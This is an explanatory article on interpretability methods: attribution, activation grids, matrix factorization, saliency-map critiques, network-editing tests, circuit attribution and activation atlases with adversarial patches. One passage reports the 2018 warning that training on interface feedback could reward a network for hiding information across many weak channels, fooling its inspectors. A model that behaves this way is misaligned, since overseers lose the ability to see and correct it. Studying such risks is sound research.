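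## How did the "Building Blocks" article combine pictures with attribution?

A feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to in general, but not whether it responded to a particular photograph or whether that response affected the network's output. In March 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* added both to the pictures in a series of interactive displays of InceptionV1. Each display divides the network's activations differently and omits some information.

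### What the network detected

The simplest display is the semantic dictionary. It takes the activation vector at one position in a photograph, replaces each neuron's index with that neuron's feature visualization, and sorts the pictures by activation. The user sees a floppy ear at the top of the list, then perhaps a snout and some fur, instead of reading that channel 412 has the value 3.7. The authors chose pictures because the network's abstractions are visual. For a network that processes audio, they expected to use sound clips.

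A semantic dictionary can mislead when its pictures don't show everything a neuron responds to. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and cars but has only one icon, so a user might see a cat in the list when the photograph shows a car. The order of the list can also mislead, because a neuron can respond strongly without affecting the model's answer.

The activation grid turns the entire activation vector at each position across the photograph into one picture and arranges the pictures in a grid, 14 × 14 for mixed4d. A user who moves from the earlier layer mixed3a to mixed4d sees edges give way to more complex shapes and parts of objects. In a second version, the area of each cell grows with the length of the activation vector, which shows where the network detected something strongly. The grid gives a good overview, but because it blends the 528 activations at each position into one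 picture, it doesn't show which neurons were responsible or how they affected the answer.

### What affected the answer

To estimate that effect, the authors used a simple formula:

attribution = activation × ∂(logit) / ∂(activation)

The second factor is the gradient. The product estimates how much the logit would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

In an invented example, a layer has two positions, A and B, and three channels, which detect floppy ears, fur and snouts. Their activations are 4, 2 and 0 at A, and 0, 3 and 1 at B. The gradients of the "Labrador" score with respect to these activations are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 at both positions.

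| | Floppy ear | Fur | Snout | Total by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 | 2.2 |
| Position B | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total by channel | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Both sets of totals add up to 2.8. The totals by position show that most of the evidence came from A, and the totals by channel show that it was mainly a floppy ear. Only the individual cells show that the ear was at A.

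The example also shows why activations alone aren't enough. The activation vectors for A and B have lengths of about 4.5 and 3.2, so an activation grid would draw B at about 70% of A's size, but B's attribution is 27% of A's.

For each position in a hidden layer, the article's first attribution display computes the attribution to all 1,000 classes, compresses these numbers into a colour and lays the colour over the activation grid. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, the display shows at a glance which regions support different classes. Moving the mouse over a position lists the classes it supports most and highlights the related positions in other hidden layers. The user can therefore follow evidence through the network, but can't see which detectors at a position supplied it.

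These maps are smooth partly because "Building Blocks" altered the gradient used to make them. InceptionV1 uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so only that activation receives any gradient. This made the maps noisy. "Building Blocks" instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, so that activations of 3 and 1 would get 75% and 25% of it, and also cancelled out the checkerboard patterns. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer show the network's exact gradient.

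A second display shows icons for the channels that contributed most to the classification. Hovering over an icon shows the classes that channel supports and a heatmap of where it responded. Clicking the icon shows the channels in earlier layers that contributed to that channel and the channels in later layers that it supports. A user can find the floppy ear detector and then look for the simpler detectors that contribute to it.

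However, adding up a channel's contributions over all positions can hide a lot. If a channel contributes +2 at one position and −2 at another, its total is zero and it drops out of the list. Many other channels have small effects, and the authors estimated that checking all of them would take a person hours.

### Making the display human-scale

"Building Blocks" concluded that an interface had to be "human-scale" as well as meaningful. In the layer mixed4d, a user could look at 196 positions, 528 channels or 103,488 neurons. A position combines all the detectors at one place, while a channel combines one detector's activity across all places, and there are far too many neurons to look at one by one. Any smaller set of groups must lose some information. The article therefore argued that a designer should choose the groups according to what the user wants to know, instead of accepting the divisions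 that come with the network.

They made such groups with non-negative matrix factorization. The program first flattens the layer's cube of activations into a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

X (196 × 528) ≈ W (196 × *k*) × H (*k* × 528)

Here *k* is the number of groups, and no entry in W or H may be negative. Each column of W shows where a group is active, and each row of H shows which channels belong to that group and how strongly. With six groups, W and H together hold 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. The user sees a few groups, each with a picture and a map of where it applies in the photograph.

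Because there are no negative entries, a group can add to the description but can't cancel out another group. This restriction makes the approximation less efficient, but in the authors' experience it made the groups more independent and meaningful. They reported no measurement of this.

The program can also approximate the gradients or attributions instead of the activations. The groups should reproduce the activations if the user wants to know what the network detected, the gradients if the user wants to know what would change the answer, and the attributions if the user wants to know what caused the present answer. The usual method minimizes squared errors, so large entries matter most. In the Labrador example, the squared activations add up to 16 for the floppy ear and 13 for fur, so a good summary of the activations must include both. The squared attributions add up to 4 for the ear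 and 0.13 for fur, so a summary of the attributions can leave out the fur with little error.

The article's own groups reproduce activations, so they can still leave out a weak detection that mattered for the answer. They also apply to only one photograph, so the floppy ear group in one picture may not match any group in the next, which makes the pictures hard to compare. The authors tried to make the groups in different layers fit together, so that users could see earlier groups combine into later ones, but weren't confident they had found the best way.

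### A grammar for interfaces

The article then describes all of these displays in one vocabulary, which it calls a grammar. The layers on display are the substrate, and the designer divides them into atoms, which can be neurons, positions, channels or groups. Each element of an interface has content, such as activations or attributions, and a presentation, such as feature visualizations or a heatmap. Operations filter the content or carry it to another layer.

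The article's example is an interface for comparing two possible classifications of one image:

| Part of the grammar | Choice in the two-class comparison |
|---|---|
| Substrate | The layer mixed4d |
| Atoms | Channels |
| Content | Activations and attributions to the two classes |
| Presentation | Feature visualizations, with a heatmap of positions when the user moves the mouse over a channel |
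| Operation | Keep the channels with the relevant attributions |

Suppose the other class in the invented example is "beagle", with gradients of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. The channel attributions to "beagle" are 1.6 for the floppy ear, 0.5 for fur and 0.8 for the snout. The floppy ear comes first for both classes, so a list of the top channels for each class wouldn't explain much. With the two sets of attributions side by side, a user can see that the ear's attribution is 0.4 higher for "Labrador" and the snout's is 0.5 higher for "beagle".

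The grammar also suggested interfaces that nobody had built. With training photographs as another substrate, an interface could show which of them led the network to treat floppy ears as evidence for "Labrador retriever". With the network's weights as a substrate, users could change the network as well as inspect it. Designers can use the grammar to list such interfaces, but not to predict which ones would help users.

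### Can users trust the displays?

The first of two doubts the article raises about its components is whether a neuron means the same thing in different images, as a semantic dictionary assumes. The article refers to the checks in *Feature Visualization* and acknowledges that many neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, fail them. It suggests showing several diverse pictures for such a neuron, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons that separate the meanings. It also argues that a detector doesn't have to be flawless to be useful, and that its mistakes can be interesting. That is reasonable if the user can recognize a mistake, but a single icon doesn't help them do so.

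The attribution formula treats the network as linear near the current activations, but parts of a network can interact. Suppose a logit is the product of two activations, ear = 2 and snout = 3, so it equals 6. If both start at zero and the ear rises first, the logit stays at 0 until the snout rises, and the snout gets credit for all 6. If the snout rises first, the ear gets all the credit. The article calls this path dependence. The simple formula gives each activation 2 × 3 = 6 units of credit, for a total of 12, twice the actual logit.

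"Building Blocks" describes attribution between adjacent layers as safe because the connection between them is essentially linear. For layers further apart, it relies on the authors' experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from the input pixels. It suggests that interfaces could show how much an attribution depends on the path, but the article's own interfaces don't show this.

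Other researchers had already found problems at the level of pixels. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, which the Distill article cites, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used two networks with the same weights that gave the same answers about handwritten digits. One took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took values from −1 to 0, and a constant in its first layer made up for the difference. For example, if a neuron in the first network multiplies a pixel by 2, a value of 0.5 gives 1. In the second network, the same pixel has the value −0.5, which gives −1, and adding a constant of 2 brings the result back to 1. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but the gradient times the input is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. By choosing a different shift, they made a checkered box appear in the attribution heatmap of a digit.

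The result depends on where zero is set. Zero is a more natural starting point for a hidden neuron in InceptionV1, where it means the neuron has detected nothing, than for a pixel, where it is a convention for storing colours. The criticism therefore applies less strongly to the Distill displays than to ordinary saliency maps.

Seven months after the article, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published a test for any attribution method in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. (Justin Gilmer had been the acting editor of the Distill article.) They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and checked whether the maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, produced nearly the same maps whatever the weights were. The maps looked much like the output of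 an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

In the gradient-times-input map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the researchers could still make out the bird after randomizing much of the network, because multiplying by the input reproduces its outlines. A person judging the map by eye would probably have found it convincing. However, the signs of the attributions lost their relation to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

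The Distill displays multiply by activations, so they could have the same weakness of mapping what a layer detected regardless of the gradients. But Grad-CAM, a very similar method, passed the test. For each channel, it averages the gradient over all positions and multiplies the activations by this average. It then adds up the channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero. In the Labrador example, it gives the same 2.2 and 0.6 as the article's formula. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, so the map could still be wrong.

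By 2020, Morcos and a colleague could cite nine papers that cast doubt on saliency methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test itself, finding that its results depended on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The paper also pointed out that researchers usually don't know what the correct map would look like.

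### Interfaces that don't mislead

"Building Blocks" holds that a display should not mislead its users about the network, and compares this standard to a principle that Mackinlay had proposed for data visualization. The standard is stricter than asking for correct numbers. If a channel contributes +2 in one place and −2 in another, its total of zero is correct, but it misleads a user who takes it to mean that the channel had no effect.

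The standard becomes harder to meet once people use an interface for training. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" expresses the hope that people could give feedback on how a network reached a decision, so that the network would learn to make the right decisions for the right reasons. This could help with biases that are hard to notice in the answers alone. Since nearly all the article's techniques are differentiable, a developer could adjust the network directly to change what the interface displays.

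The "Building Blocks" article also warned that training would then reward a network for looking right in the interface, and that "this may lead to the model fooling us". For example, if people object to one prominent channel, training might spread the same information over hundreds of channels with small attributions. An interface that shows only the top few channels would no longer show the problem, even though the network's behaviour stayed the same. The article doesn't test this, but it describes a long tail of weak channels where such information could go.

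### Testing an interface by editing the network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to a network that plays a video game, then tested the findings by changing the network. The game, CoinRun, generates a new level each time, and the player has to avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The network takes one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time as input, and outputs probabilities for its next action and an estimate of its chance of success, called the value function.

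The interface plays back a game and shows which objects raise or lower this estimate, as "good news" and "bad news". It uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had proposed in 2017. Instead of using the gradient only at the current activations, the program computes it at ten points on a straight line from zero to those activations and takes the average:

attribution = activation × (average gradient along the line)

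For the product of ear and snout, this gives 3 to each, which adds up to the correct 6 if the average is exact. The straight line is still only one of many possible paths, but the attributions now add up to the difference between the network's estimate and its estimate at zero.

The group also factorized the attributions instead of the activations, which "Building Blocks" had suggested for users who want to know what caused an answer. This grouped the channels by their effect on the network's output. Feature visualization gave only clouds of colour beyond the network's first layer, so the icons are patches of real game images. "Building Blocks" had said that designers could swap one component for another, and this interface did so successfully.

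The network failed about one level in 200, and the interface usually helped the group see why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw, and the network, which had no memory, jumped towards it. In another game, the network's estimate of success rose briefly from 95% to 98% because it mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. These examples were hand-picked, however, and the explanations, though plausible, could be wrong.

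For a stronger test, the group tried to blind the network to one kind of object at a time. They took the combination of channels, *v*, that the interface had identified as the buzzsaw detector and changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored that direction:

P = I − *v v*ᵀ / ‖*v*‖²

Multiplying an activation vector by P removes the part that lies along *v*. For example, if *v* is (1, 0, 0), the vector (4, 2, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0). If the interface had identified the detector correctly, the edited network should run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. The group did the same for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

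| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Multiple or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The buzzsaw edit increased failures at buzzsaws about 34-fold and left other failures almost unchanged. This is much better evidence than a convincing picture, because the interface led to a prediction that could have been wrong. The other edit was less selective. *Understanding RL Vision* reports no statistically measurable effect on the network's other abilities, but failures at enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97. Enemies can change direction, which may explain the increase.

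When the group made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited one. The edited network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the interface had missed. Further edits made the network at most about 50% blind to buzzsaws by this measure without affecting its other abilities.

The editing test showed that the network used the detectors, but it didn't test whether the interface gave the attributions the right signs. Some signs were strange. The same buzzsaw detector had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one at a neighbouring position. Hilton and colleagues suspected that the cause was features that occur together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing them should raise the network's estimate by 2%, the network can add 1%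 for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and its estimates will be the same. A user who sees a negative attribution for the wall may conclude that the network avoids walls, and no ordinary level would show otherwise.

The approach also depended on the network's training data. The group trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features in the interface made sense. On average, they could interpret 20% of the features with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000, while the networks' success rate on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. The group proposed that interpretable features tend to arise when the training data are diverse enough, but called the idea "highly unproven". The ratings were subjective, the researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels, and they stopped once the trend looked clear.

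### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no generally correct way to compute attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as which starting point it compares the input with and which path it takes from there. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes a heatmap also states its assumptions. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure reliability either. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) discusses the objection that common measures unfairly penalize changes in an attribution.

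Much of the work has moved from photographs to language models, where researchers use attribution to find circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To measure the effects exactly, researchers run the model on this sentence and on an altered one, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. They have to repeat this for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference in activation by the gradient. This is the formula from the Distill article, except that it measures differences from the activations on the altered sentence instead of from zero.

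Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and found that attribution was among the best ways to locate circuits. They scored circuits of different sizes by how far their behaviour was from the whole model's, with 0 as the best score. On the sentence task with Qwen-2.5, a small language model, random circuits scored 0.72, attribution patching 0.15 and a version with integrated gradients 0.02.

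The exact method scored only 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had run it on fewer examples because it was slow, but they also point out that it tests one connection at a time, and the effects of single changes don't always predict the effect of many together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which some parts of a model make up for changes to others. It adjusts the gradients to estimate a joint effect, and notes that whether this is the right quantity depends on the question.

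The simple formula is also still in use. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) multiplies activations by gradients, with zero as the baseline, because this takes less computation, and then checks the results with integrated gradients. Like *ADAG* (2026), it first freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values. *ADAG* explains that this makes the attributions add up correctly without changing the output for the given input. The explanation then applies to a simplified model that matches the real one on that input. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes gradient methods as needing little computation and suitable for models with billions of parameters, but dependent on a local linear approximation.

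"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) said that the exact attribution method didn't matter for its purposes, because a designer could easily substitute another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows how much the choice can change what a user sees. It compared two current methods on six tasks and five language models, and the methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. When each method picked a circuit for the same task, the two circuits shared 23% of the components that appeared in either one. One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 56%. For most tasks, removing a circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so the circuits mattered even though the methods disagreed about their contents.

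The direction of an effect is still a problem for attribution, as it was with the buzzsaws. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changes the strength of each of 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a language model, and compares the effect with the feature's attribution. With a linear probe, attributions from integrated gradients and from SHAP, another widely used method, had a correlation of about 0.26 with how much a feature mattered. Their correlation with the direction of its effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation for the probe's own weights was 0.41.

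## How does an activation atlas map a whole layer, and what did it reveal?

Each display in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows what InceptionV1 did with one photograph, so a user would have to look through thousands of them, and remember them all, to learn what a layer can represent in general. Going through the neurons one at a time isn't much better, because each layer has hundreds of channels and they rarely act alone. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet. English words are all made from the same 26 letters, but a list of common words gives a much better idea of what people can say in English than the alphabet does.

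Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI collected the combinations of activations that real photographs produce in a layer and drew them on a single map. They called the map an activation atlas and published it in Distill in March 2019.

### From a million photographs to one map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run one million photographs from the training set through the network. From each photograph, keep the activation vector at one random position, away from the edges.
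2. Place all the vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average and put it in its cell.
5. Label each cell with the class that its vectors support most.

In mixed4c, a layer near the middle of the network, each vector holds 512 numbers. Carter and colleagues placed these vectors on a plane using UMAP, a program that finds each vector's nearest neighbours in the original 512 dimensions. It then pulls neighbours together on the plane and pushes other points apart. The resulting map preserves some of the local arrangement, but distances between far-apart regions mean little.

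notebook.community's *Simple Activation Atlas*, a copy of the released code, makes a small atlas from 100,000 vectors. It looks for each vector's 20 nearest neighbours, measured by angle, and uses a 20 × 20 grid, so a cell holds 250 vectors on average. It leaves out any cell with ten or fewer. In the published atlases, the size of a cell can also show how many vectors it contains.

The program labels each cell by computing each vector's attribution to every class, using the formula from "Building Blocks", and averaging the results within the cell. A patch of water may count towards "seashore" in one photograph and "hippopotamus" in another, so the label shows only the class that such patches support most on average. In early layers the labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence of the class.

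### Drawing an average

The simplest way to draw an average vector *v* is to search for an image whose own activation vector *h* has the largest possible dot product with *v*, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. But the dot product also grows when *h* merely gets longer, so an image can score well by activating many channels strongly, including the wrong ones. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors:

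score = (*h* · *v*) × cos(*h*, *v*)ⁿ = (*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

Suppose *v* has length 1. One image produces an activation vector of length 20 at 60 degrees to *v*, so its dot product with *v* is 10 and its cosine is 0.5. Another produces a vector of length 8 in the same direction as *v*, so its dot product is 8 and its cosine is 1. The misaligned image scores higher on the dot product alone. Multiplying by the squared cosine (*n* = 2) changes the scores to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and 8 × 1 = 8, so the aligned image scores higher. The released code sets *n* to 4, as does *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), which reused the procedure to study how a network's width affects its features. With *n* = 4, the misaligned image scores about 0.6.

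The code also whitens *v*, which adjusts for some channels always being more active than others. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have average squared activations of 100 and 1, and a cell's average vector is (10, 2), whitening divides each entry by its channel's average square and gives (0.1, 2). The second channel now has the most influence on the picture because 2 was unusually high for it, whereas 10 was normal for the first. When channels are correlated, the code multiplies *v* by the inverse of the whole correlation matrix. Carter and colleagues found that whitening improved the pictures but did not fully understand why.

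### What the maps showed

The mixed4c atlas shows animal heads at the top left. Further down, it shows fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, sand, beaches and water. The other side of the map has text at the bottom and people above it, with round fruit further left.

Some labels name things that are missing from the pictures. Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "stingray", so the network apparently uses water as evidence for sea animals. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but the layer responds to people in many ways, and these responses count as evidence for things people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people in the pictures all had a similar skin colour, and Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from the training photographs.

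Atlases of successive layers show concepts separating. Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. In mixed4b, animals and people occupy different areas, with some fruit and other food between them, and by mixed4e these areas have divided into what Carter and colleagues call "peninsulas" of related concepts. Concepts also merge. Sand and water are separate in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but in mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, a single picture contains both. Carter (2019) follows "cabbage" through three layers in Google's announcement. The pictures that support it are very unspecific in mixed3b, show leaves that could belong to any plant in mixed4c, and show leaves curled into balls in mixed5b.

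The changes in the pictures are better evidence than the shapes on the map. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021) shows UMAP tearing apart a continuous surface, because points that shouldn't be neighbours repel each other. A gap between two peninsulas may therefore come from the layout rather than the network. Carter and colleagues gave a similar warning about paths they traced across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd. They found these paths after flattening the data and didn't know what the paths looked like in the original space.

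### How the network recognizes a fireboat

To study one class, Carter and colleagues made cells more transparent the less they contributed to it. For "fireboat", three kinds of picture stood out in layer mixed4d: windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". The two classes differed mainly in their surroundings, with water behind fireboats and buildings behind streetcars.

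This account of how the network builds a complex concept from simpler ones is plausible but weakly supported. Carter and colleagues picked the areas by hand and didn't test the explanation, which they could have done by painting over the cranes in photographs. The plus signs also come partly from the attribution formula, which treats the layers after mixed4d as linear. If a crane and water affected the network's output only when they appeared together, the atlas would still show them as separate contributions.

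Carter and colleagues also made atlases from only the vectors that support a chosen class. They tried two ways of choosing these vectors, which give different maps. Suppose a vector from open water adds 0.2 to "snorkel" and less to every other class, while a vector from a fish adds 3 to a class of fish and 2 to "snorkel". Choosing vectors whose top class is "snorkel" would leave out the fish, so the map would not show that the network associates fish with snorkelling. Choosing vectors that add at least 1 to "snorkel" would show that association but leave out the water.

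In these class atlases, the evidence often includes an object's usual surroundings. The atlas for "red fox" shows snowy and wooded backgrounds as well as pointed ears and white snouts, and the one for "ibex" shows rocky hillsides as well as horns.

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues set each vector's horizontal position by the difference between its attributions to the two classes. A vector with attributions of 3 to "scuba diver" and 1 to "snorkel" lies two units towards the "scuba diver" side. They set the vertical position with t-SNE, another layout program, to keep similar vectors together.

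On the scuba diver's side, one picture showed something round, shiny and metallic, and its strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark's side looked like a baseball. Red stitching on white leather apparently activated the same detector as a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", noodles appeared on the wok's side.

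### The baseball and the whale

If baseball stitching counts as evidence for a shark, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network label the whale a shark. Carter and colleagues tested this by pasting in a small baseball, and the network's top answer changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

They then tested sets of ten patches, each set including the one from their example, on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs. This rose to about half when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size. That choice gives every patch several attempts, so two in five is the better estimate of how often a patch works in a fixed position.

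OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives some of the results behind these averages. Adding a patch of noodles changed the classification from frying pan to wok 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time. It notes that the more successful patches often exploited a detector that responds to two different things, as the baseball patch did. The noodles exploited a correlation, since woks in the training photographs probably contained noodles more often than frying pans did. OpenAI considered this kind of error more worrying because biases against groups of people can arise in the same way.

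A patch can also change the model's classification just by hiding part of the whale. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which hides as much of the photograph but contains no stitching. This control doesn't show whether other objects would also make the model classify a whale as a shark. Testing that would require patches of objects the atlas did not suggest.

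The experiment is still the strongest evidence in the article. The atlas led people to a specific and surprising prediction about the network, and the prediction held up on many photographs that they hadn't chosen individually. A person might have guessed the effect of the noodles without an atlas, but probably not the effect of the baseball. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, Carter says the group hadn't known about a failure of this kind until the atlas revealed it.

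It's much less clear how often an atlas leads to a correct prediction. Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons reveal no such patch, that some pictures suggest patches with no effect, and that they tested only one network. They don't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't tell how far to trust a new guess from an atlas. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) describes a case where feature visualization apparently suggested nothing useful for turning Indian elephants into African ones, two classes that share many features.

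Carter and colleagues expected that another method would find such patches more systematically. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell built one in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). Their program needs people only to interpret the results. It first generates artificial patches that push photographs towards the intended class. It then searches 265,457 natural pictures for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network, and keeps the ten that work best. It found successful patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples they knew of, three of which apparently came from the atlas article.

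Casper and colleagues then ran the program on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network often confused. Of the 50,000 patches it found, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the intended class. When the classes were unrelated, such as jeans and fire engines, only one patch in 1,000 worked that often. Whales and sharks, or snorkellers and scuba divers, were therefore favourable pairs for the original experiment.

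### What the map leaves out

An atlas contains only what the sampled photographs contain. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but a detector that rarely responds can still be missing, especially because the code drops nearly empty cells. They also saw that this dependence could be useful, since running an unfamiliar set of photographs through a known network would produce a map of what the photographs contain.

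Averaging can also create combinations that no photograph produced. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0) and half are (0, 4), the picture shows their average, (2, 2). A finer grid might separate the two groups. The atlas depends on the grid, the layout program and its settings. Carter and colleagues say that the wrong cell size can hide important features.

A clustering program, which sorts vectors into groups without flattening them first, should avoid some of this. Carter and colleagues tried several, but the pictures looked worse to them. Their choice is open to the earlier objection that researchers keep whichever procedure gives pictures they like. They also preferred a flat layout because it lets the program redraw the map on a finer grid as the user zooms in, while every region stays in its place. The needs of the interface thus helped determine the mathematics, as "Building Blocks"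 had said they should, but this made the map somewhat less accurate.

Unlike an activation atlas, *TopoAct* (2019) groups 300,000 activation vectors in their original space, which avoids the distortion caused by flattening them first. It draws the groups as a graph that preserves the relations between them. Next to the picture of a group's average, it shows up to 15 pictures of single vectors from the group, so the user can see whether the average is typical.

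Most fundamentally, the atlas loses information about how activation vectors combine. Like the activation grid, it shows only finished mixtures of channels. A user who sees a picture of sand and water together can't tell what would happen if grass replaced the sand. Carter and colleagues thought that matrix factorization, which "Building Blocks" had used to group channels, might recover some of this structure, but they didn't know how. *DORA* (2022) maps the units of a layer instead of averaged activations and places units that represent similar things close together. This keeps each unit visible but doesn't show which units work together in real photographs.

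Finally, atlases of different layers or different networks don't line up. Similar features appear in random places on each map, so a user has to find the mammals again every time. Carter and colleagues admitted that a reader could learn hardly anything about the difference between two slightly different models from their atlases, and that this made atlases inadequate for researchers who want to improve a model.

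### Maps of newer models

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, used nearly the same procedure on UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of human tissue. They used t-SNE for the layout, and for each grid cell they looked for an image whose activations matched the cell's average as closely as possible, instead of maximizing a score. They also recorded which kinds of real tissue the activations in each grid cell came from.

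Unlike Carter and colleagues, they tested their atlases on experts. Four pathologists independently assigned a class to each cell's picture. Gustav and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Classes | Agreement on atlas pictures |
|---|---|
| Nine types of tissue | 0.58 |
| Smallest set of cancers, adenocarcinomas grouped together | 0.82 |
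| Smallest set of cancers, all types separate | 0.59 |
| Eleven cancers, adenocarcinomas grouped together | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancers, all types separate | 0.11 |

Gustav and colleagues argue that agreement fell because the cancers themselves look alike, since the pathologists also agreed less on real images of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement on the ordinary feature visualizations they made of the nine tissue classes was only 0.31, compared with 0.75 for real images of the same tissue. Generated pictures can therefore lose a lot of what a pathologist needs. These figures measure only whether the pathologists saw the same thing in a picture, and Gustav and colleagues say agreement doesn't validate the model.

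For the nine types of tissue, labels computed by attribution agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other, which supports the labels on atlas cells. Most of the earlier limits remain. The atlas depends on the sampled images, the layer and the layout program, and it shows only averages.

Sparse autoencoders address the lost structure more directly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one on a vision transformer's activation vectors, each from a single image patch. The autoencoder might rewrite a vector as 3 × "water" plus 2 × "crane", with every other feature at zero. A researcher can then remove "crane" and see how the model's behaviour changes, which an atlas of averages doesn't allow.

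These features still need some kind of map, because there are thousands of them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, has a page for each of 16,384 features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The page for a feature that responds to code for TensorFlow, a machine learning library, gives a short explanation written by another model and lists the features whose directions are closest to its own. Such a list avoids the errors of flattening hundreds of dimensions into two, but it shows only one feature's neighbours, not the whole layer.

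*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) presents interactive atlases for two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. The atlases cover every layer and contain 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. They show lists of genes instead of pictures. Kendiukhov compared each feature's top 20 genes with five biological databases and found a significant match for 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's.

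Features that are often active together form groups in these atlases. The measure compares how often two features are active together with how often this would happen by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ P(both active) / (P(one active) × P(other active)) ]

If two features are each active 1% of the time and both are active 0.1% of the time, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is about 3.3. Kendiukhov found 141 groups of features that tend to be active together in Geneformer. In the model's first layer, one group concerns cell division and another the immune system. Kendiukhov's atlases show both the separate features and their common combinations, while the 2019 atlas showed only combinations.

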